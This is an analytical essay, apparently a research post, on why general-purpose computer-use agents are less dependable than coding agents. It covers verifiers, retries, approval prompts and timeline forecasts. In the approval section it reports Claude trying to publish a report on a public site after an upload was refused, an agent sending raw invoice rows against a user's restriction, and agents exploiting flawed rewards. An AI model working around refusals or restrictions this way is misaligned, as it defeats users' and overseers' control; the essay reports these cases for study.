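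Ordinary changes don't seem to be a large part of the problem, since cosmetic changes on OSWorld and failing tools in the Princeton study did only limited harm. Blocking and deception are harder to assess, because tests on imitation websites include only the obstacles their designers put there and can't show how often agents meet these problems on the open web.

### METR's judgement tasks

If hard-to-check results are a major cause of unreliability, agents should also do badly at technical work that requires judgement. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included a few such tasks, chosen because they matter for automating AI research.

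In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. Faisal notes that a promising design can still be unusable.

Designing a useful evaluation is hard for people too, so the result would mean more if it could be compared with the share of human designs that METR's staff would accept. The failure is still informative because current models can write the code for an evaluation but have difficulty choosing something worth measuring. In METR's June tests, Mythos 5 had a similar problem with an open-ended research task, making poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

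In another November task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset (LMCA), from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), since it had already used that dataset in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes how the dataset works. It contains 287 positions and 763 critiques of them, all written by people. A human rater scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, such as its correctness, its clarity and whether it addresses a central part of the argument. The model reads the position and the critique and gives its own seven scores. For a reasonably clear critique, its error is

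0.5 × |Δ overall quality| + 0.2 × |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 × |Δ clarity| + 0.1 × |Δ correctness| + 0.05 × |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 × |Δ single issue|,

where Δ is the difference between the model's score and the human rater's. Dead weight refers to material that adds nothing, and single issue to whether the critique sticks to one point. A model that is off by 0.2 on overall quality and by 0.1 on centrality times strength, but matches the rater on everything else, has an error of 0.12. For an unclear critique, overall quality and clarity count for half each.

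A model can therefore lose points for a defensible opinion that the rater did not share. The dataset also shows that "hard to check" often means that checking takes a lot of human work. Once a person has rated the critiques, a computer can score any number of models against those ratings, and a company could use the ratings for training. But each new critique needs another human judgement, and a few hundred ratings is far fewer than the number of attempts that reinforcement learning uses.

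Faisal reports that METR had few judgement tasks and mostly estimated how long they would take people, so the results can't support a precise time horizon or a trend. They do show that doing well on long software tasks doesn't guarantee good judgement in related research work.

### Is the divide really about code?

The evidence so far suggests that how easily someone can check a result may matter more than whether the work involves code. The table gives an example of each combination.

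| | A computer can check the result | A person has to judge the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software and AI research | Claude Opus 5.5 beat researchers' published code on 28 of 48 tasks | METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful |
| Other work | Claude Fable 5 completed 86% of short desktop tasks | Epoch AI's staff found no piece of work acceptable as it stood |

In both rows, the agents did well when a computer could check the result and badly when a person had to judge it. The comparison is very loose, because the desktop tasks take people about two minutes and the others take much longer. But it fits poorly with the idea that models are simply good at code and bad at everything else. METR (2026) makes a similar distinction in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it calls a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". It based that judgment mainly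 on a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which has a very clear measure of success.

Checkable tasks tend to be easier in other ways. Understanding AI notes that most AI tests use tasks that are well defined and self-contained as well as easy to verify. Naam argues that test designers favour clear-cut tasks, even within computer science, because they need to score the results mechanically. When an agent does well on such a task, the clear instructions may have helped as much as the automatic check. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving agents the same clearly written software tasks with and without tests to run.

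Some results don't fit the explanation that agents do better when work is easy to check. OpenAI's coding agents do far better at monitoring training runs than at writing inference and serving code. Yet engineers can measure the speed of serving code and compare its outputs, whereas spotting trouble in a training run can call for judgement. The serving tasks may have been so much harder that being easy to check didn't make up for it.

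OSWorld 2.0 poses a more serious problem for the explanation, because software grades its tasks automatically, yet agents' horizon there is still far shorter than on METR's software tasks. But the software can grade them only because the designers built a simulated environment and decided in advance what the right result was. Similarly, the graders in Agents' Last Exam can rely on results that experts had already produced. In ordinary office work, neither the agent nor its employer has a correct result to compare against. Programmers, however, often write tests for their own use before anyone has solved the problem, so a coding agent can check its work against them as it goes.

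Todd (2026) challenges this view most directly in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, arguing that people mistake AI's weaker performance on hard-to-check work for a failure to improve. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on such work. On Harvey LAB, a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Models have also improved steadily on LMCA since 2023, and on that trend they would match human experts in the first half of 2028. In Todd's view, checkability is a matter of degree. The usual training methods still work when checking is slow, though they take longer, and skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others.

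This is a good argument against the claim that progress will stop on work that can't be checked automatically. It is weaker as evidence of dependability, since a model that completes 16% of legal tasks still fails about five in six. Todd's examples also come mostly from work that someone has found a way to score, so they may leave out the work that is hardest to check. He also cites the growing sales of partly AI-written books, but being good enough to sell is a much lower standard than being safe to leave unsupervised. If hard-to-check work is a couple of years behind, checkability explains part of the gap, even if the gap is only a delay.

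Checkability also varies from one request to the next, and some errands are easier to check than some programming tasks. A program could largely verify the answer to "Find the cheapest refundable flight to Boston that lands before eight tonight", but not the answer to "Make this code easier to maintain". An agent may well be more dependable at finding the flight than at improving the code, at least until it has to pay. If it pays for the wrong flight, the traveller can see the mistake on her bank statement at once, but noticing it won't get her money back.

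## Ways to make general-purpose agents more dependable

Developers can make a general-purpose agent more dependable by checking its work and letting it try again, replacing its mouse clicks with code, or training it in simulated offices and shops. These methods give general tasks some of the advantages that programming already has. Developers can also have the agent ask questions, wait for approval, or take on a smaller job, which leaves part of the work to a person.

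### Checking the result and trying again

The agent attempts the task, a checker accepts or rejects the result, and the agent starts again after a rejection. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and f the share of bad results that the checker accepts. If the checker passes every good result, the chance that an accepted result is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If an agent succeeds 60% of the time, and a checker accepts all of its correct results and a fraction f of its wrong ones, then 94% of accepted results are correct when f is 0.1, and 75% when f is 0.5. With f at 0.1, allowing up to three attempts instead of one raises the chance of getting an accepted result from 64% to 95%, but the chance that an accepted result is correct stays at 94%.

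*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that this ceiling holds however much computing power the agent uses. In the paper's coding experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because with further attempts the harm from accepted wrong answers outweighed the benefit of extra right ones.

Retries can make accepted results less reliable, because some tasks are beyond the agent. Suppose the agent always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the rest. After one attempt, 94% of accepted results are correct. But if the agent may try ten times and the checker judges each attempt independently, the checker will eventually accept a bad result on 65% of the impossible tasks, and only 70% of accepted results will be correct.

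A good checker therefore matters more than a large number of attempts. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu et al., 2026) describes a checker that looks for evidence after the agent has stopped. It explores the application, turns the request into a list of requirements, and tests each one by taking screenshots or reading files and databases. It doesn't count the agent's closing message as proof, and it gives no verdict if the evidence is insufficient. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) presents Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which works from the screenshots of a web task and selects the most relevant ones for each requirement.

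Real checkers also reject some share r of good results, so p becomes p(1 − r) in both places where it stands alone in the formula. The last column of the table shows the effect for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time.

| Checker and test | Bad results accepted | Good results rejected | Accepted results that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One AI judgement, OSWorld | 28% | 25% | 80% |
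| VeriCUA, OSWorld | 14% | 29% | 88% |
| WebJudge (older), web tasks labelled by Microsoft | 22% | 33% | 82% |
| Universal Verifier, same tasks | 1% | 32% | 99% |
| WebJudge, web tasks labelled by outsiders | 40% | 12% | 77% |
| Universal Verifier, same tasks | 8% | 31% | 93% |

The 8% figure is probably a better guide than the 1%, which comes from a set of 140 runs where 1% of the failures is about one run. Even at 8%, 93% is a big improvement on 60%. The method requires a longer check after each attempt and a little more than two attempts per accepted result, partly because the checker rejects almost a third of good attempts.

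Checking the work and retrying closes part of the gap with coding agents for desktop and office tasks, where a computer can inspect the files and restore them before another attempt. It helps less with errands such as booking a flight, because the agent can't read the airline's records the way VeriCUA could read the databases behind the apps in its Android tests. The check also has to happen before any payment, and whenever the checker can't decide, the job goes back to the traveller.

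### Letting the agent write code

Many general tasks amount to changing files or records, which an agent can do with a script. *CoAct-1* (2025) describes a system in which one agent assigns each part of a task either to a programmer agent, which writes scripts, or to an operator agent, which clicks. The system completed 60.8% of the original OSWorld tasks, a record at the time, in about 10 steps on average, while a comparable agent that only clicked needed 15. If each step were 99% accurate and the agent could not recover from errors, taking 10 steps instead of 15 would alone cut the failure rate from 14% to 10%.

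*Tactile* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) kept the ordinary applications but gave Codex a tool that operates their controls directly where the software allows it. Elsewhere, the tool finds where to click by reading the text on the screen. With this tool, Codex's success rate on Mac desktop tasks rose from 41.1% to 50.0%.

However, agents can do worse with ready-made commands than with the screen. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. Some agents could use only the screen, and others only a library of commands written for those applications.

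| Tasks completed | Through the screen | Through commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% |

Gaps or faults in the library caused 94% of the failures that the researchers examined, and it could produce only 37.6% of the results that the graders checked for. When the researchers added the missing commands, GPT-5.5 completed 69.3% of the tasks. That is an upper limit, because they used the graders' requirements to decide what to add. The researchers also barred agents from editing files with their own scripts, which a coding agent would normally do. Using commands was much faster, at about three minutes per task for GPT-5.5, compared with nearly eight for GPT-5.4 using the screen.

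Working through a screen may no longer be much of a handicap for agents. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built software for tasks such as finding a room in a simulated building, and offered agents the same operations through a screen and through text commands. Scores differed by at most four points, and were higher with the screen on two of the four sets of tasks. Code probably helps most with file handling, text editing and repeated operations, which *HybridCUA* (2026) identifies as needing long series of clicks.

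For work on files and company records, code can turn a general task into something close to a programming task. *ASIL* (2026) proposes doing this for ordinary software by giving agents access through file formats, scripts and direct connections. However, somebody has to build and maintain those connections for every program, and a shop may not offer one. In Zhou and colleagues' browser tasks, GPT-5.5 completed 35% through commands, while GPT-5.4 completed 88% through the screen.

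### Practice in imitation offices and shops

Developers build simulated copies of shops and office systems, where tasks can be restarted and scored automatically, unlike real errands. They generate the tasks together with programs that check the results, and use them for reinforcement learning. Aggarwal and Welleck credit this training, along with earlier practice at clicking accurately, with much of the progress in computer use over the past two years.

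If no program can check the result, an AI model can write a rubric for the task and grade the agent against it. Rosset and colleagues recommend two separate scores. One is a yes or no on whether the user got what they wanted. The other measures how well the agent worked:

process score = points earned / points available,

counting only the requirements that turned out to apply. An agent that finds the right product but runs into a login page without a password gets full marks for its work and still fails on the outcome. A training system that saw only the failure might teach the model to avoid the steps it had done well.

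AI-written rubrics often include requirements nobody asked for or deduct points repeatedly for one early mistake. When the same model writes and applies a rubric in one go, it tends to choose requirements that suit whatever the agent did. Better rubrics accounted for roughly half of the Universal Verifier's improvement in agreement with people. The verifier's human designer needed three weeks and 32 experiments to develop it, while an AI research agent reached about 70% of that quality in a day.

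The effort matters because a lenient grader rewards bad work. The checker that comes with WebVoyager, a set of web tasks, passed 74.6% of the runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. The Universal Verifier passed 37.9%. If its verdicts are right, about half of the runs that WebVoyager's checker would have rewarded were failures. (The true share is probably lower, since the Universal Verifier also rejects good work.)

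There is little evidence that simulated practice carries over to real work. Aggarwal and Welleck entered Gemini models in four competitions on 3D scenes and video, using the same computer-use scaffold and changing only the software it operated. The entries placed first, second, third and sixth, which suggests that skill with one kind of software helps with another. But these competitions had little in common with office work, and the software included specialised tools that did part of the work. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) surveys more than 300 training environments and argues that skills transfer between tasks with similar mental demands, even if the tasks look different. This argument is based on a map of the abilities each field needs, so it is more a reason to expect transfer than a measurement of it.

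There are also reasons for doubt. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can exploit badly designed rewards or learn quirks of the simulation, and that moving them to real systems remains hard. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that agents need to keep learning as software updates and users' goals change. A convincing test would be to train one copy of a model in imitation shops, then compare it in real shops with a copy without that training.

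Training could still do more than any other method here to close the gap with coding agents, because developers pay for it and users don't have to do anything extra. It works best for skills that many people need, such as noticing a fee at checkout, but it can't teach an agent what a particular user has left unsaid, such as a traveller's plans for Friday.

### Asking before guessing

An agent that lacks a detail can ask for it. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted information from the instructions for tasks that models could already make good progress on, then ran each task with and without a way to question a simulated user. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 succeeded at least once in three runs.

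| | Full instructions | Information missing | Missing, but the agent can ask | Runs with a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks with online tools | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Office tasks | 62% | 34% | 40% | 87% |
| Programming | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Asking questions recovered all of the loss in programming but only about a quarter of it in office work. The comparison is rough, because the office tasks came from just 13 originals and the programming set contained more deletions that an agent could work around. Asking isn't always necessary, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of programming runs and succeeded on 79% of tasks whether or not it could ask.

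Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When told that the user was sitting beside it, the model asked 266 questions in 300 runs with online tools, and its partial credit rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. It therefore got about two-thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions, which suggests that an agent can save its user many interruptions by asking only about important gaps.

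The timing of clarification also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, supplied missing information at fixed points in a run. On tasks with online tools, an unclear goal cut the chance of at least one success in three attempts from 80% to 40%. Clarifying the goal a tenth of the way through restored the chance to 78%, but doing so halfway through raised it only to 44%. Information about which file or data source to use stayed useful for longer. Some of the task groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

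On their own, the models asked for clarification too late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions on office tasks, on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are now a year old, but the remedy, settling the goal before starting, is simple enough to build into a scaffold.

A clear request can also make many retries unnecessary, as it did for GPT-5 and Claude in the OSWorld experiment by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues. When an agent asks for clarification, it hands some work back to the user, but this is usually work that only the user can do. For example, a traveller can say in ten seconds whether she would rather arrive at midnight or leave at dawn.

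### Approval before an action that can't be undone

Approving an action differs from answering a question because the user has to spot a mistake that the agent has already made. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the user knows how the agent made the file.

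In one study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four designs. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With a prompt that repeated the user's original restriction and explained where the file came from, they approved 24%. This more detailed prompt raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and slightly lowered approval of legitimate requests, from 92% to 86%. With a plain log of the same facts, volunteers approved 33% of the unsafe requests, but the study was too small to show whether the detailed prompt's layout worked better than the log.

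Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how common and how serious the errors are. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests and five are unsafe. Ordinary prompts would take about 27 minutes and let through 2.8 of the five on average. Detailed prompts would take 55 minutes and let through 1.2. Catching each additional error would therefore take about 18 minutes, which is worthwhile to prevent the mistaken purchase of a non-refundable ticket but not to catch a badly worded draft.

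Real users are probably less careful than these volunteers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that programmers approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session contained a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of testers refused it. People who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused about 5% of the time. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting that check, and the testers had no files of their own at risk, but other evidence also points to fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear.

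Agents can request approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the agent can act freely, cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. An errand can't be finished inside a sandbox, because the email has to reach the landlord. But a user can approve a whole plan instead of each step, and people seem to take plans more seriously, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests saving extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. For the cancelled flight, the user would approve the itinerary and, separately, the payment.

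Refusing an agent's action isn't always enough, because agents tend to look for another way to finish the task. At Anthropic, when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and an automatic check stopped it.

In Wajo's test of its assistant Fo, caution on errands meant that the user had to reply more often. Olieslagers and colleagues report that even on tasks where the user would agree to the action, Fo needed 0.42 replies per run, compared with 0.06 to 0.19 for the three models with basic instructions. But 85% of Fo's runs on the trust tasks reached the goal without a violation, compared with 48% to 66% for those models. That is a good trade for most people if the result holds outside Wajo's own simulation. Still, approvals leave the user to catch the agent's mistakes. Automatic checks reduce that burden, but only for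 dangers that their designers foresaw. Where Fo had no such check, as when someone invited its user to a meeting, it committed the user as readily as the version without any guardrails.

### Narrowing the job until it can be tested

A company that wants an agent to handle refunds can start with only returns under $50 that arrive within 30 days and have an order number. Software can check the customer, the amount and the date, while staff handle all other requests. The company then runs the agent on old cases, fixes what fails and tests it on new ones before letting it issue refunds.

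If an agent passes n representative cases without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least

0.05^(1/n).

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time takes 59 test cases with no failures, and showing a success rate of at least 99% takes 299. A shop that handles thousands of similar returns can easily find that many cases. A traveller who has one flight cancelled a year can't, though the maker of her agent could run the test across many users. The test has to be repeated if the model or refund policy changes.

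The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* describes a December 2025 survey of 306 practitioners, with 20 in-depth interviews, which found that simple, tightly constrained agents under close human supervision were still the norm among businesses. Models have improved a great deal since then, so companies may now give their agents more freedom.

Splitting a broad job among several narrow agents can help or hurt, depending on the task. The Decoder also reports on 180 experiments by Google and MIT researchers. Teams of agents did about 80% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where they could research news, filings and risks separately. They did 40% to 70% worse on planning tasks in which every step depended on the previous one. Rebooking a trip is closer to the planning tasks, because the hotel depends on the flight and the flight depends on the meeting.

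Narrowing an agent's task can make it at least as dependable as a good coding agent, but only on the work it still does. If simple returns make up 40% of requests, staff still handle the other 60%, along with any simple returns the agent passes on. The traveller can also narrow her errand by asking for the cheapest refundable flight that lands in Boston before eight, but she must first decide when to travel and what matters to her, which leaves the agent only the search.

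## Forecasts of when general-purpose agents become dependable

If general-purpose agents keep improving at their recent pace, they will take about two years to reach the time horizon that coding agents have today, and about two and a half years to complete 99% of one-hour tasks. Both figures are extrapolations from very rough measurements, and reasonable changes in the assumptions shift the second by years. Most published forecasts concern software and AI research, and none of those discussed here gives a date by which a personal agent could run errands unsupervised.

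### How long catching up would take

If general-purpose agents have a time horizon one-fiftieth as long as that of coding agents, which fits the estimates for computer use in both 2025 and late 2026, they need about 5.6 doublings to reach today's coding horizon (2^5.6 ≈ 50). That would take 23 months at four months per doubling, or more than three years at seven months per doubling, the rate METR first reported for software.

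Coding agents will improve in the meantime. If both horizons double every four months, the ratio is still 50 after 23 months, and it never shrinks. Catching up requires general-purpose agents to improve faster. If the ratio starts at R, and the doubling times are G months for general work and C months for coding, the horizons meet after

log₂(R) / (1/G − 1/C) months.

If the coding horizon is 50 times as long as the general one and doubles every four months, a general horizon that doubles every three months would take more than five and a half years to catch up. If the general horizon doubles every two months, it would catch up in 23 months. If it doubles every five months, the ratio would grow from 50 to about 115 in two years.

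In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) asked why AI had automated so few ten-minute jobs when METR's time horizon for software tasks was already an hour. Thomas Kwa of METR predicted in the comments that benchmarks closer to economic value would be harder by a constant factor, but that performance on them would improve at similar rates. Another commenter expected slower improvement. So far, horizons in computer use have grown about as fast as in coding, as Kwa predicted, but that is only one field.

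The ratio may also stop being useful. Cotra points out that people nearly always split a year-long software project into smaller pieces, so agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months. If it does work, the coding horizon would become practically unlimited and the ratio would become enormous, even though personal agents would be no worse at errands.

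A fixed threshold is more useful than the ratio to someone deciding whether to give an agent a task. If general-purpose agents keep improving at a steady rate, they will eventually pass any such threshold, no matter how far ahead coding agents are.

### How the date depends on the standard

Going from 50% to 99% success on tasks of the same length takes about six doublings of the time horizon under the half-life model and nearly eight under METR's logistic curve. If each doubling takes four months, this would take 24 to 31 months, longer than general-purpose agents would need to reach the current time horizon of coding agents.

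The table applies the logistic curve, with METR's average slope of 0.6, to an agent that in December 2026 completes half of its one-hour tasks. The OSWorld 2.0 results imply roughly this level for computer use.

| Required success on one-hour tasks | Doublings needed | One every 4 months | One every 7 months | One every 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 2.3 | autumn 2027 | spring 2028 | spring 2029 |
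| 90% | 3.7 | spring 2028 | early 2029 | summer 2030 |
| 95% | 4.9 | summer 2028 | autumn 2029 | autumn 2031 |
| 99% | 7.7 | summer 2029 | summer 2031 | summer 2034 |

A 15-minute errand is a quarter as long as an hour-long one, so it comes within reach two doublings sooner, or eight months at the fastest rate in the table.

It is unclear which row to use. Ho suggested that real tasks often require a success rate of 95% or more, but was unsure of the right figure in general. A traveller buying a non-refundable ticket might want the bottom row, but the top row could be enough for someone asking for a list of hotels.

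The dates for high success rates are probably too early. The same curve predicts that an agent with a one-hour horizon completes 95% of two-minute tasks. On the original OSWorld's two-minute tasks, Claude Fable 5 completed 86%. A curve that passes through 86% at two minutes and 50% at an hour is much shallower, and reaching 99% on one-hour tasks then takes more than 12 doublings. That moves the date from the summer of 2029 to early 2031, even at four months per doubling. (This mixes results from two models and two benchmarks, and some of OSWorld's remaining failures may come from faulty tasks.)

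The doubling time is uncertain too. For METR's software tasks, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. Faisal gives the latest figure as 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Progress could speed up more if AI takes over more AI research. It could also slow, because companies cannot keep raising their spending on reinforcement learning at the recent rate forever.

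One reason to doubt the four-month doubling time for computer use is Nguyen and Fithian's finding that software tasks get hardly any harder for AI as they lengthen from about 2 to 30 minutes of human time. The computer-use horizon has risen from about two minutes in 2025 to between 40 and 75 minutes, so most of its growth was in that range. If desktop tasks follow the same pattern, the recent doublings were easier to achieve than the next ones will be.

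Errors in the starting point matter less. The possible 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler found in METR's software horizons would shift a forecast by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the fastest rate. Correcting the fitting mistake that METR found in March cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which shifts a forecast by little more than a month at that rate.

### What forecasters expected of personal agents

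*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario of AI progress that ends with AI far more capable than people. Its account of mid-2025 distinguishes general-purpose agents from specialised ones. Companies advertise "personal assistants" that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses and that ask before they buy anything, but few people use them. Meanwhile, specialised coding and research agents begin to transform their professions. The scenario describes the agents of 2025 as impressive in selected examples but "in practice unreliable".

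In February 2026, two of the scenario's writers judged its passage on personal assistants correct (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, did struggle to find users. They called the passage on coding agents fairly accurate, citing Anthropic's Claude Code, whose usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. The writers were grading their own work, and a prediction that new products will disappoint is easy to get right. But the scenario did correctly predict that coding agents would become useful before personal assistants.

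Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario, and in July 2026 they revised that figure to about 75%. At 75% of the predicted pace, a development that the scenario places two years after publication would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027.

METR made the most explicit forecast for fields where agents lag. In July 2025, after comparing nine benchmarks, it wrote that horizons of seconds or minutes might grow to days or weeks within five years. Growing from two minutes to an eight-hour day takes about 8 doublings, and growing to two working weeks takes about 11, so the forecast requires a doubling every five to eight months. The horizon for computer use has grown faster than that, and at four months per doubling it would reach a working day around the end of 2027.

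Even then, agents would fail half of day-long tasks, because the forecast uses 50% horizons. METR also expected all benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, partly because tasks that are easy to run and score are easy to use for training. Researchers may tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, which would make progress look faster than it is across work in general.

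Anson Ho argued in 2025 that longer horizons would not automatically lead to automation. Models could already write a reasonable email faster than any person, yet hardly anyone let them manage their inbox. To answer a message about an old project, an agent may need to know what two people said over lunch and how its user likes to turn down requests. Recording enough of daily life to supply this information would raise privacy and security problems that a better model would not solve.

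Ho has also made a forecast about his own job at Epoch AI. Hong and colleagues report that after AI failed every task in his February trial, he expected this to change by the end of the decade. Read literally, his forecast would come true if AI succeeded at a single task. Hong and colleagues give no dates, but they expect Epoch's staff to hand over each task once AI meets their standard for it, as the staff have begun to do with basic charts.

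### Forecasts about AI research

The boldest recent forecasts are about automating AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led several forecasters to predict earlier dates. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, but would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

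Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point where a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

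The group works at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, and used several methods to date the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
| --- | --- |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
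| Keeping only the runs of the group's existing model that match METR's new estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it would be if they were independent, because most of them rely on evidence from Anthropic, much of which outsiders can't check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Even on its most aggressive settings, the group's own model had put the chance of an acceleration as large as the one the group now infers at less than 4%. A surprise that large is a good reason to revise the forecast and to be cautious about the new one.

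Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's estimate would require. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training, so they would have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so under a simple model their own work would have to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Each further improvement is harder to find, which suggests a speed-up of about ten times today. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. If the resulting improvements in AI speed up research further, Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

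An AI able to automate all white-collar work could presumably also handle general-purpose tasks such as rebooking a flight, so the 35% to 65% estimate is the closest thing here to a dated forecast for general-purpose agents. It implies much faster progress than the recent trend, in which horizons doubled about every 17 weeks. For the agent in the earlier table to reach 99% reliability on one-hour tasks by the end of 2027, its horizon would have to double about every seven weeks, or about every five weeks for tasks that take a full working day. Lifland and colleagues expect progress to accelerate, but their evidence comes from research and engineering, where companies have the most reason to apply AI and can measure many of the results.

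The main dispute is whether these gains carry over. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review called this the central question raised by METR's November update. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the Princeton reliability study, told the magazine he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

Another co-author, Arvind Narayanan, drew the opposite conclusion from the same Anthropic chart of automated research tasks that Lifland and colleagues extended. He expects companies to hand AI every task they understand well enough to specify. People would keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to put into words, so they would still limit the overall pace. As a precedent, he cites software teams where AI now writes nearly all the code. These teams release software moderately faster but still need engineers.

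This argument applies well to errands. A traveller whose flight is cancelled can ask an agent to "find a refundable flight before eight", but noticing that the cancellation also affects her hotel and a colleague's plans is work between tasks. The precedent is inconclusive, because today's coding agents still have trouble with vague requests. An agent that could work out the missing tasks would remove the bottleneck, and Lifland and colleagues are in effect predicting that companies will soon build one.

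### What is missing for everyday tasks

Nobody in this debate has forecast when general-purpose agents will run errands dependably. The forecasting-panel questions reported by Todd and by Lifland and Kokotajlo cover maths, programming, revenue and how much work people do with AI's help, but not how often a personal agent will succeed or how much harm it will do. No prediction market that these forecasters cite covers those last two topics either.

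A useful forecasting question would need to specify the tasks, the standard for success and who judges the results. One example is whether, by the end of 2028, an independent tester will find an agent that completes 95% of 300 ordinary errands on real websites in each of three runs, without spending money or sending messages beyond what the user agreed to. The hardest parts would be choosing the errands and getting the companies' permission to test.

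The AI Futures Project has had a similar problem forecasting when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that it is unclear what time horizon that point corresponds to, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

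In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, as he estimates, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The requirement for personal agents is even less clear, because an agent that can complete longer tasks doesn't necessarily know what its user wants.

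### How earlier forecasts turned out

People who expected fast AI progress have recently been more accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

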